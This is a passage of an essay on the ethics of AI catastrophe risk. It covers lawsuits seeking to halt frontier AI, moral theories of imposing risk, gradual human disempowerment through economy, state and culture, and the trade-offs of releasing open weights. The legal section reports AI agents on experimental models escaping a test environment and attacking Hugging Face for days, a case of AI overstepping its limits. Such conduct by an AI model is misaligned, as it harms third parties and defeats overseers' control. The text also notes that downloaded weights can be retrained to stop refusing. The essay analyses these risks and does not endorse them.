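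Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". Elon Musk of SpaceX has spoken of "civilization destruction". Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Two days before the suit, Anthropic told prospective investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

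These statements are weak evidence of how large the risk is. Altman added that people would create great companies in the meantime, Amodei's phrase covers more than extinction, and executives may gain from making their products sound powerful. The statements are better evidence of what the executives believe. Someone who dynamites a building while believing there is a one-in-four chance that people are inside acts recklessly, even if the building is empty.

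An executive could reply that rivals would continue even if their own company stopped, so the company adds only the difference between the total risk with it and without it. That difference might be negative if the company is more careful than its rivals. But all five companies can make this argument, and making it does not reduce the total risk. Suing them together weakens the excuse but does not remove it, because a Californian judge cannot bind a developer in China. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale because it fears falling behind China.

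Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. By 13 November none of them had filed an answer and no court had ruled. Florida had made a similar demand in September, when it asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI said then that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that states should seek policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

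The nonprofits have a harder case than California, which sued OpenAI within a week of them and also called the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns an attack that has already happened. In July, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The attorney general calls this "entirely foreseeable". The nonprofits cite the same attack, but they want a judge to prevent a far larger harm that may never occur. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds their evidence of danger increasingly persuasive but doubts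 that it gives a court the authority to suspend a whole field of technology. Unpredictability alone may not justify a suspension, since governments let people fly even though engineers cannot predict everything an aircraft will do.

The companies also face a suit making the opposite complaint. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust claim that they coordinated to slow AI down, at their subscribers' expense. If both suits succeeded, the companies could neither race to develop AI nor agree among themselves to slow down, so a public authority would have to set the pace.

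### Four answers to a moral question

The moral question underlying the legal one is when some people may expose everyone to a chance of catastrophe. Forbidding people to impose any risk on others would rule out driving, so a theory of risk imposition has to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones before anyone knows the outcome.

On the **expected value** view, people should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose an AI project has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the people alive today have 40 years left on average. The risk shortens their average life expectancy by 0.4 years, or about five months. If the project would otherwise give everyone six more months of life through better medicine, it is worth the risk. If the chance of death were 25%, survivors would have to gain more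 than 13 years. The economist Charles Jones shows in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) that longer lives can justify much larger risks than extra income, which usually justifies only small ones because it is worth less and less to people as they get richer.

A calculation of this kind does not answer people who object that they never consented to the risk. Nozick took that objection seriously, but he saw that if imposing any risk without consent violates a person's rights, hardly anyone may do anything. One solution he considered at length is to allow some risky activities on condition that those who run them compensate their victims. That works when a delivery robot hits a cyclist, but after human extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

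The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson instead suggests that people have a right not to be put at risk, but that others may override it if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the people exposed to it. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, but most pedestrians also use cars, buses or ambulances. AI development doesn't yet meet this condition. The worker in Manila faces the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in San Francisco, may lose a job to the same technology, and has no say in how carefully the companies test it.

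Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf and cannot add their complaints together, so a million headaches never outweigh one death. Some contractualists, such as Johann Frick, judge each person's prospects beforehand, or *ex ante*. On this view, if a vaccine protects ten million children from a dangerous disease but will kill about one in a million of them, no child has a reasonable objection, because each is safer with it.

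Other contractualists, such as Sophia Reibetanz, judge risks *ex post*, by how people end up. About ten children will die from the vaccine, and their complaint is about losing their lives, however small each child's chance of dying was beforehand.

Both versions have awkward results. If a doctor learned the names of the ten children but could not exempt them, the *ex ante* contractualist would have to treat the programme quite differently, although the same number would die. The *ex post* contractualist has trouble allowing air travel, because over millions of flights somebody will almost certainly die, and no passenger's convenience outweighs a life.

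### Independent and shared risks

Suppose an AI project exposes each of eight billion people to a 1% chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 80 million, but this figure does not reflect an important difference.

The risks might be independent, as they would be if everyone used a medical AI whose rare fatal errors were unrelated. The death toll would then almost certainly fall within 40,000 of 80 million, which is roughly the toll of the Second World War. The range is this narrow because the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far a result strays from the average, is √(8 billion × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 8,900 deaths. The chance that everyone survives is 0.99 to the power of eight billion, a decimal with almost 35 million zeros before the first nonzero digit.

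The risk might instead be fully shared, as it would be if a single system could escape human control and kill everybody. There would then be a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everyone does. This difference matters to insurers because they can predict the total of independent losses and cover it, but a loss that strikes every customer at once can bankrupt them.

Suppose again that everyone who survives gains six months of life. Considering only people alive today, the theories give these verdicts:

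| Theory | Independent risks | Fully shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Allow | Allow |
| Actual consent | Forbid | Forbid |
| *Ex ante* contractualism | Allow | Allow |
| *Ex post* contractualism | Forbid | Allow |

If people gained nothing, or something trivial, instead of the six months, all four theories would forbid the project in both cases. With the six months, expected value and *ex ante* contractualism both permit it, because each person gives up about five months in expectation to gain nearly six. This assumes that people weigh a chance of death strictly in proportion to its size, which a cautious person might not do. Anyone who insists on actual consent must reject the project, because at least one person in eight billion would say no.

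Only the *ex post* contractualist treats the two cases differently. When the risks are independent, some people will almost certainly lose 40 years so that others can gain six months, and those who lose can reasonably object. When the risk is shared, there is only a 1% chance that anyone will have such a complaint, so the complaint counts for about five months. Eight billion people would have the complaint at once, but this makes no difference because they cannot add their complaints together.

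So the only theory that distinguishes the two cases implies that the chance of extinction is easier to justify than the certain loss of 80 million people. This has some plausibility, because nearly eight billion survivors profit from other people's deaths in the independent case, while nobody gains at another's expense in the shared case. But most people would probably find the verdict hard to accept, because they think the end of humanity is worse than the sum of the deaths it involves.

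### People who do not exist yet

Some philosophers explain this by counting the people who would otherwise have been born. Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, adopts this definition and gives Ord's examples, which include extinction, a permanent dystopian dictatorship and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation.

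About 130 million babies are born each year. At that rate, 130 billion people would be born over the next thousand years. Extinction would prevent all of those births, while 80 million independent deaths would leave nearly all of them unaffected. A 1% chance of extinction therefore means an expected loss of 1.3 billion future lives, on top of the 80 million present ones. By this count, the shared risk is about 17 times worse than the independent one, and the ratio grows with the number of years counted.

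The project now fails the expected value test. Six months for each of eight billion people comes to 4 billion years of life gained, while 1.3 billion lives of 70 years come to 91 billion years lost. Its defenders could reply that better medicine would also help future people, which over a thousand years could make up most of the difference. Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gives the best answer, which is that waiting ten years for a safer version of a technology loses only ten years of its benefits, whereas extinction loses all of them. A utilitarian who counts future people therefore has a strong reason to support a pause that makes AI safer, and much less reason to support a permanent ban.

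By the same arithmetic, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 130,000 future lives in expectation. A government could use that reasoning to justify alarmingly heavy burdens on people alive now.

Contractualists mostly avoid this problem, because someone who never exists cannot object to anything. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017) argues in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* that extinction wrongs existing people, by cutting their lives short or making them suffer, and that preventing future lives wrongs no one. Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that living people have a larger stake in humanity's survival, because much of what they do now, such as cancer research, would lose its point if they knew that humanity would die out soon after them. Living people can object to extinction on that ground, but the objection is weak when the chance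 of extinction is 1%, since few researchers would stop their work over a risk that small.

### Disagreement about the odds

The 1% in the example is an assumption, and people who have studied the matter disagree widely about the real figure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among forecasters with excellent records and 3% among AI experts. Months of exchanging arguments did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. Both figures are now out of date because AI has changed so much, but nobody has found a method that would settle the dispute.

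A gap of that size is large enough to change whether the project is worthwhile. At a 0.38% risk, a gain of less than two months of life for survivors would justify it, while at 3% they would have to gain about 15 months. Two people with the same moral principles but different risk estimates could therefore disagree about whether a gain of six months is enough.

Disagreement about the size of the risk creates a problem for public reason, the requirement that political power be justified by reasons all reasonable citizens can understand and accept. Rawls thought that citizens deciding basic questions of justice could appeal to the conclusions of science only "when these are not controversial". A judge who froze AI development because of a 25% risk would be relying on a controversial estimate, and so would a government that let the companies continue because it considered the risk negligible.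 Public reason normally favours leaving people alone when the case for coercing them is disputed, but here leaving the companies alone exposes everyone else to a risk, and the estimate used to justify that is also disputed.

Rawls also argued that people who lack reliable odds should pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, provided that the alternatives could end in something intolerable and that they care little about gains beyond what they can secure anyway. Stephen Gardiner (2006) turned these conditions into a precautionary principle for environmental policy. AI could end in extinction, which is intolerable, but only some people care little about the gains. A healthy person with a comfortable income may not need what AI could bring, but a patient with an incurable disease may need it desperately. Stopping could also end badly, for instance in a pandemic that a better model would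 have helped to contain.

A more promising approach is to argue about who should bear the burden of proof. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October want courts to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Drug companies already have to show that a medicine is safe enough before they sell it, and people with very different estimates of AI's dangers might accept a similar rule. But a requirement to "ensure" alignment would amount to a ban if applied strictly and a formality if applied loosely, so somebody would still have to decide how much safety is enough.

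The AI companies' executives have the weakest claim to choose a level of risk for the world, because nobody outside their companies authorised them to do so. A superior court judge in San Francisco has public authority but answers only to local voters and higher courts. Congress would be better placed. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the Democrats who won control of Congress in November stress the need to regulate AI.

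Voters in Amsterdam could have shifted the burden of errors onto foreigners, but anyone who votes for a shared risk of extinction also bears that risk. Voters can still choose it to gain benefits that foreigners and later generations will not receive. They also need to know what they are accepting. According to the attorney general, OpenAI claims it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. A legislature that depends on such a company for information can't make an informed choice about risk, so a duty to monitor and disclose has to come first.

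### Lazar on political will

In *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, Lazar warns against dismissing the possibility that artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, "might kill us all". But Lazar thinks the governance problem of preventing this is "mostly about implementation and political will". On this view, prevention is quite feasible, though people will probably make a mess of it, and the problem is not very interesting for a philosopher. Lazar finds the technical problem of aligning such systems much more interesting.

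There is a good case for this view. Utilitarians, Rawlsians, libertarians and republicans can agree that a company should not cause human extinction without settling their other differences. They could all support independent testing, inspection and penalties for concealment, but no government has been willing to impose them. On 29 September OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord that asks companies to commission outside safety checks. The accord has no mandatory timeline and no sanction, as EconoTimes points out, and more work in moral philosophy would not have changed that.

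However, the companies propose to risk extinction for the sake of large gains, not to cause it, and the theories disagree on questions that determine whether they may. An official writing a safety standard must decide whether a one-in-a-thousand risk is acceptable, whether benefits to patients can offset it, and how heavily to count people who are not yet born. Political will cannot settle these questions, and an official who avoided them would still answer them by default.

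Prevention also has political drawbacks. Lazar points out that AI's risks give governments a reason to centralise authority, and that governments might avoid the worst risks but badly damage liberal democratic values in the process, for example by watching everyone who could train a dangerous model. Lazar also calls "ought we build it at all?" an obvious but under-examined question. That question is hard to answer without a theory of acceptable risk. Lazar's view is therefore most convincing in a narrow form. Governments that would sacrifice anything to prevent extinction need little more than the will to do it, but they need a theory to decide how much sacrifice is reasonable.

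### If nothing goes wrong

In the example, the project most likely goes ahead, nobody dies and everyone gains six months. That outcome would not by itself show that the critics were mistaken. Suppose someone points a revolver with a hundred chambers and one bullet at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger, but the gun doesn't fire and the neighbour sleeps on. Legal philosophers disagree about whether the neighbour has been harmed. Claire Finkelstein argues that exposure to risk is itself a harm, while Stephen Perry thinks that a person who escapes the danger has usually lost nothing. But nearly everyone would say that the neighbour has been wronged.

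A theory of distribution does not easily explain what is wrong with imposing a risk that never causes harm. If only what people end up with matters, no one has lost anything. The theory could treat safety as one of the goods a society distributes, which helps when the risks are unequal, as when a city puts a chemical plant beside its poorest district. But everyone shares a risk of extinction equally. Raising that risk from 1% to 50% would keep it equal, so a concern for equal shares cannot explain why the higher risk is so much worse. The difference principle does a little better, because it could condemn a risk that left the worst-off with poorer prospects than they would otherwise have had. It also supports the complaint of a worker in Manila who bears an equal share of the danger and gets hardly any of the profits, but it would not support the same complaint from a shareholder who was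 richly paid for bearing that danger.

Republican theory offers a more natural explanation. For Pettit, a slave is unfree even if the master never interferes, and Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm argue in *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022) that imposing a risk can be wrong for a similar reason. If a few executives can decide at will what danger everyone else lives with, everyone else depends on their judgement, whether or not anything goes wrong. This fits the nonprofits' complaint that no other industry is allowed to regulate itself when it develops products this dangerous.

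As with unreliable autonomous weapons, though, democratic control does not make every danger acceptable. If a fully accountable legislature approved a 10% chance of extinction in return for slightly cheaper electricity, it would dominate nobody, but its decision would still be outrageous. *Ex ante* contractualists can explain this better, because they judge the decision by the prospects it gave people at the time, and anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allowed such a trade. Their explanation also covers the case of the sleeping neighbour. But it offers little guidance on who should have made the decision, so a critic of the companies needs both theories.

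Both theories, like the lawsuit, apply only where there is a decision to judge. Bales describes a catastrophe that builds up as separate harms, such as disinformation and rising inequality, make one another worse. In that case, there may be no single training run for a court to stop.

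## Gradual disempowerment through the economy, culture and the state

A court order against training more capable models might prevent a sudden catastrophe, the kind of danger that the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls a decisive existential risk. The catastrophe that Bales describes is closer to what Kasirzadeh calls an accumulative risk, in which smaller harms weaken a society's institutions until the society collapses from a shock it would once have survived.

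*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) develops the accumulative idea furthest. It argues that people could slowly and permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, because AI would do the work that all three now need people to do. This could happen without anyone deliberately seizing power. If this is right, lost jobs, unresponsive governments and a culture that no longer serves people have a common cause.

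### Six claims

The argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. Two things keep them responsive. People act on them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
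4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company can use its wealth to change a law, for instance, and the new law can make it richer still.
6. If all the systems drift together, people may end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

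The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit alignment, which comes from deliberate influence, from implicit alignment, which comes from dependence on people. Suppose a government wants to close half its village schools to save money. Parents can vote against it, which is explicit alignment. But a government that taxes wages, even a dictatorship, also has its own reason to keep the schools, because people who can read earn more and pay more tax. People easily overlook implicit alignment because no society has ever managed without human work.

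In the economy, the two kinds of influence, consumer spending and labour, support each other. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, so companies mostly produce what people want to buy. People can afford to buy it largely because workers receive about 60% of national income.

Suppose an economy produces $100. Workers earn $60 and spend all of it, while owners receive $40 and spend a quarter of that, so consumers direct $70 of production. Now AI cuts the workers' share to $20. If owners still spend a quarter of their $80, consumers direct only $40 of production. The other $60 goes on whatever companies and governments want, such as data centres.

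The workers need not be poorer. If AI also made the economy five times larger, their 20% would come to $100. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies labour's share is higher than the level that would maximise wages, so a technology that reduced the share could raise pay. The result assumes competitive markets and would not hold if the share fell because a few companies had gained the power to set prices. Even if pay rose, consumers in the example would direct 40% of production instead of 70%, a change that wage data alone would not show. The same paper warns that democratic governments could become less stable if workers own little of the capital.

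Workers do not always gain influence from being needed, however. After the Black Death, labour was scarce across Europe. English peasants eventually won higher wages and more freedom, but lords in much of eastern Europe bound their peasants more tightly to the land. Needing people's work can be a reason to coerce them as well as to please them. Whether workers gain depends on whether they can refuse to work, and so partly on law and force. This weakens the second claim, though people whom nobody needs still have one less way to resist.

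### From replaced workers to weaker voters

Suppose banks, insurers and law firms replace most of their office staff with AI. Wages fall and profits rise. The government collects less from personal income and payroll taxes, which supply more than 80% of US federal revenue, and has to collect more from companies that sell or use AI. It now gains less from having educated and healthy citizens, and loses more if an AI company moves abroad. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects the AI industry to pay more tax in exchange for a say in how the money is spent.

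The government then starts to use AI for its own work. Once software runs the tax office and machines patrol the streets, officials can no longer stop the government by striking, nor soldiers by refusing orders. A politician who ignores citizens still risks losing the next election, but no longer risks lost revenue, strikes or mutiny. The companies that supply the revenue can press for looser rules, replace more workers and make the government more dependent on them.

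So far, the best evidence for the first step concerns only young workers. The second step follows almost directly from the first, because a government cannot tax wages that nobody earns. It is much less certain that a government with another source of money stops representing its citizens.

The chain also makes the obvious remedy, a public dividend, look risky. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using the state to correct the economy shifts the burden onto the state, and works only while the state stays responsive. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing the tokens that AI models process, starting before governments lose all incentive to look after people. The timing is sensible, but the tax would itself give a government income that does not depend on its citizens. Legislators would therefore need to promise the money to citizens in a way that later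 governments could not easily undo.

### Governments that live on oil

Oil has already given some governments an income that does not depend on their people. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy described Iran as a rentier state, meaning one that relies on payments from abroad. Such a state can buy off some opponents and repress others without having to tax anyone. Later scholars reversed an American revolutionary slogan to "no representation without taxation".

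The evidence for a resource curse is weaker than the phrase suggests. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner find that the politics of oil-producing countries have differed widely by region since the early 1980s. Latin American producers became democratic, while Middle Eastern ones stayed autocratic. Most African producers moved towards democracy and then stalled, and Southeast Asian producers split between democracy and dictatorship. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and remained democracies throughout.

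Smith and Waldner think that if oil harms democracy, it does so almost only in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there, they suspect survivorship bias. The small Gulf monarchies appear in the data because they survived as separate states, and counting each of them makes oil look worse for democracy than it is. After correcting for this, Smith and Waldner find no evidence of a political curse, and they suggest that oil may have helped some new democracies last.

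Not all oil-rich autocrats neglect their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 a person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. The paper on token taxes is therefore wrong to say that most Omanis live in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend oil money on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did in the 1970s.

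Norway needed no such threat. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. Its public fund has grown to more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian.

This is good news for established democracies if AI changes only where the money comes from. But even governments with oil money have still needed people. Norway still taxes wages, and Oman's sultan needed soldiers to fight the rebels. If AI also did the work of soldiers and police, the threat of revolt that helped Omanis would be much weaker. The oil states show that a government with its own income can still serve its people, but not what a government would do if it needed nobody.

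### Who would be left in charge

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop the comparison with oil in *The intelligence curse*, a 2025 essay series. They argue that states and companies invest in people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. AI that replaces workers would remove the first reason and weaken the second. Competition would also make generosity difficult, because a state that spent its AI revenue on its citizens could fall behind one that spent it on more AI.

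Drago and Laine suggest a warning sign that anyone can check, the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They say the curse is taking hold as the share from AI companies approaches those oil levels. The measure is useful, but Norway's example shows that it is a poor guide to how a government will behave. One reader of the series also objected that Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which is poor despite its vast mineral wealth, differ in too many ways for a comparison to reveal what breaks the curse.

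Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, explores a worst case but says it is unlikely. The danger comes more from other people than from AI. A feudal lord lived off peasants but needed them, along with a steward, a blacksmith and a butcher, and owed them protection in return. Carvalho imagines a rich family converting its car factory to make robots that farm its land, cook its meals and clean its house. The family no longer needs staff or customers. It pays almost no tax, because it sells nothing and pays no wages. Measured GDP could fall even though the family lived better.

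Carvalho adds a mechanism that the other accounts mostly lack, in which people become less capable. In 2023, Google DeepMind's AlphaCode went from matching the median entrant in programming contests to beating 85% of them. A student who reads this has less reason to learn to program. If many students give up, the same system will beat a larger share of the next generation without having improved, and employers will have more reason to use it. This is a hypothesis about incentives, and people might instead study harder or learn from the machines, as Go players did after AI beat their champions.

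The proposed remedies differ because they address different causes. Carvalho wants competition authorities to limit how much of the economy any company controls, and would choose some legislators by lot. Carvalho accepts that if very capable AI became cheap enough for anyone to run, AI companies would have less market power, but elites could still stop needing workers. Drago and Laine doubt that reformed institutions would withstand the incentives, so they also want technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful. They would spread AI widely, even though this would make it easier to misuse.

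In both accounts some people end up with great power, but Kulveit and colleagues think even those people might lose it. A chief executive who hands decisions to AI because competitors have done so may stay rich for years but be unable to change what the company does.

### Culture and the people who make it

Culture has always depended on people to make it and pass it on, which limited how harmful it could become. A belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them. AI can write stories, choose what people see and keep them company, and it bears none of the consequences if the ideas it spreads are harmful.

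In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) considers culture the most important of the three systems because it shapes what people want. People notice when they lose a job, but they may feel content while AI gradually changes their values. This makes the claim hard to test, since the public could look equally content whether AI had captured its values or served them well. Sahoo's main remedy is permanent citizens' assemblies that would set binding values for AI in cultural life, but if AI had already changed the members' values, their decisions would reflect the change. Sahoo would therefore require approval before companies release new kinds of cultural AI, which helps only if the assemblies start work early.

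*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's picture of reality, or lead the user to judgements and actions that don't fit the user's values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. With hundreds of millions of users, even a rate that low would affect many people.

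Users also tended to rate these conversations more highly than others. This weakens the case for relying on consumer choice to keep AI companies responsive, because a company that gave its customers more of what they rated highly could make the problem worse. However, a man who sends his wife an apology that Claude wrote does not lose influence over the state by doing so. *Who's in Charge?* distinguishes such episodes from the permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

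### Property, votes and good advice

Some critics of the thesis think everyone could live as pensioners do, on income that the law protects. People could own index funds, which hold small stakes in many companies, and so share in the profits of AI without predicting which company will win. Governments could tax the rest of those profits.

*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, casts doubt on whether owning capital would protect people. Passive investors would struggle to keep their share of a rapidly changing economy, since much of the growth might come from new companies that no index fund held. Many people also have little to invest. The poorer half of American households owns only about 1% of the country's corporate shares. Above all, property is secure only while the state enforces it. Pensioners can rely on courts and police partly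 because they live among millions of workers whom the state still needs.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) makes a similar argument about voting. It proposes a new kind of corporation that would make AI agents legally answerable for harm, and considers the objection that such corporations could accumulate much of the economy. Part of its answer is that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But Kulveit and colleagues predict that elections will matter less even if no one abolishes them, so keeping the vote does not answer their argument.

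*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how that might happen. Officials who face one crisis after another turn to AI because human deliberation is slow. They gradually lose the expertise to question its recommendations, and elected representatives end up approving them as a formality. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if the public has formal ways to contest decisions. These figures come from equations for an imagined future, not data about any government, so they are no guide to timing. The idea that officials lose skills they stop using is more plausible than the numbers.

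Other critics argue that if AI systems were aligned, so that they reliably did what their users wanted, a user could ask whether a decision would reduce people's influence and act on the answer. On this view, gradual disempowerment requires either AI that works against its users or a small group that controls everyone else's AI, and both are familiar dangers. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion page for *Gradual disempowerment* expected the owners of capital to remain human and to understand what their systems were doing, provided that, among other conditions, no global war broke out and AI systems did not gain strong property rights before people could trust them. The commenter also wanted more concrete scenarios and better evidence, which is fair, since the paper's main evidence about states that don't need their citizens comes from the disputed case of oil.

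The best reply is that good advice does not remove competition. Suppose ten shipping companies each have an honest AI adviser, which warns that if AI makes all the decisions, the owners will soon be unable to understand their own business. An owner who keeps a human board takes a week over a decision that a rival's AI makes in a minute, and loses customers. All ten owners may therefore ignore the warning even though they believe it.

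They could instead agree on a rule, or ask a government to impose one, as companies and governments have done with working hours and pollution. So the critics are convincing about people who would lose power only because they failed to notice, but less convincing about people who notice and would lose too much by stopping on their own. Those people depend on governments still being responsive enough to help.

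### One mechanism, several complaints

Kulveit and colleagues ask only whether today's economies, states and cultures serve human preferences, and they state that their argument does not address whether these systems are just. That is a reasonable limit for an explanation of how people lose influence, but it leaves open whose preferences should count and how people should share what the systems produce.

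Suppose the mechanism works exactly as described and affects three people in one town. AI replaces a translator, who loses an income and wants a share of the gains. A retired teacher may have a generous pension and still votes, but the government no longer has to care, and the teacher objects to having no real say. A singer who writes in a minority language loses her audience to songs that AI generates in the majority language. She may have enough money and as much say as anyone else, but she wants her language to survive. A payment that satisfied the translator would not satisfy the other two. Liberals also disagree about whether a state owes the singer anything. Some think it should stay neutral between ways of life, while Will Kymlicka argues that people need a secure culture of their own to make meaningful choices. Knowing that the three losses have a common cause does not settle that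 dispute.

Someone could accept the whole explanation and still deny that anything has gone wrong. Another LessWrong reader agreed with nearly every point in the essay on capital ownership, and thought humanity would probably lose its power however strictly governments regulated AI. But the reader did not think a peaceful loss would necessarily be bad, and suggested that people who find it disturbing may be showing loyalty to their own species. A utilitarian who believed that AI systems could have good lives might agree, but someone who thinks people should govern themselves would object even if everyone were comfortable.

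Why the outcome is wrong also depends on who ends up with power. If Carvalho's elite can feed or neglect everyone else as it pleases, a republican can object that the rest of humanity lives like the slave of a kind master. If competition forces every executive and official to follow what AI recommends, Pettit's definition of domination fits badly, because no person can interfere at will. A better objection would then be that people have lost collective control, which Lazar counts as a separate value and which people can lose without anyone else gaining it.

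A subsistence farmer in Niger had almost no influence over the world economy before AI, so she has little to lose from gradual disempowerment. If disempowerment is wrong because people lose influence, she has hardly any complaint, while office workers in rich countries have a strong one. If the wrong is having too little influence, she has had a complaint all her life, and AI did not cause it. A policy that restored everyone's 2020 level of influence would fully compensate the office workers but still leave her with almost none.

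## Releasing model weights, where one danger is traded for another

Drago and Laine want ordinary people to have powerful AI of their own, and they accept that some would misuse it. A company makes the same trade when it publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Late in 2026, two companies released open-weight models close to the best in the world. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December.

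The developer of a closed model such as Claude keeps control of the weights, so it can refuse requests, look for signs of abuse and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. People who download a model's weights can train it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot withdraw their copies. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Someone who runs Kimi, an open-weights model, can change how it behaves but cannot look up the data Moonshot trained it on.

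### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models in days. On 3 December, Kimi matched the score that a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier on a broad index of abilities. Ergo was 177 days behind. Other measures give longer gaps than Kimi's. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, put the lag at about 4.4 months in September in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), based on the length of the tasks that models could complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares closed models with GLM-5.3, then the best open model at hacking and other cyber skills.

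An average can also hide large differences between tasks. Amazon (2026) reported that Kimi beat the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 on one public coding test. But on the longest tasks in a private test that Amazon drew from its own work, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded 72.6% of the time, Ergo 20.5% and Kimi 13.1%. As Raschka points out, closed developers may also have reached their scores privately before releasing anything, so the real gap is probably wider than the public one.

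The gap between closed models and comparable open ones gives defenders some warning. If a closed developer finds that its new model can break into hospital networks, hospitals have a few months before anyone can download a model that does the same. That may be long enough to repair software, but it is much too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. During those months, nobody else can match the closed model, which gives its owner an advantage.

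### What spreads with the weights

In July, 25 American technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter against early restrictions on open weights. In 杨's account, *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*, they argued that open models let many people share in AI's benefits, and that closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands without outsiders noticing. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Nvidia has an obvious interest in open models, since it sells chips to the people who run them as well as to closed developers. But the companies were right about closed models, because the OpenAI systems that attacked Hugging Face in July were experimental ones that the public could not download.

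Openness also has benefits. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. A singer who works in a minority language can hope for more from a project like this than from a company that could drop her language if it stopped being profitable.

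Released weights can also be used to cause harm. Moonshot said it had removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi's training to limit misuse (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The removal therefore took away less than ten percentage points of a gain of almost sixty, and a skilled user could try to restore the missing knowledge with further training.

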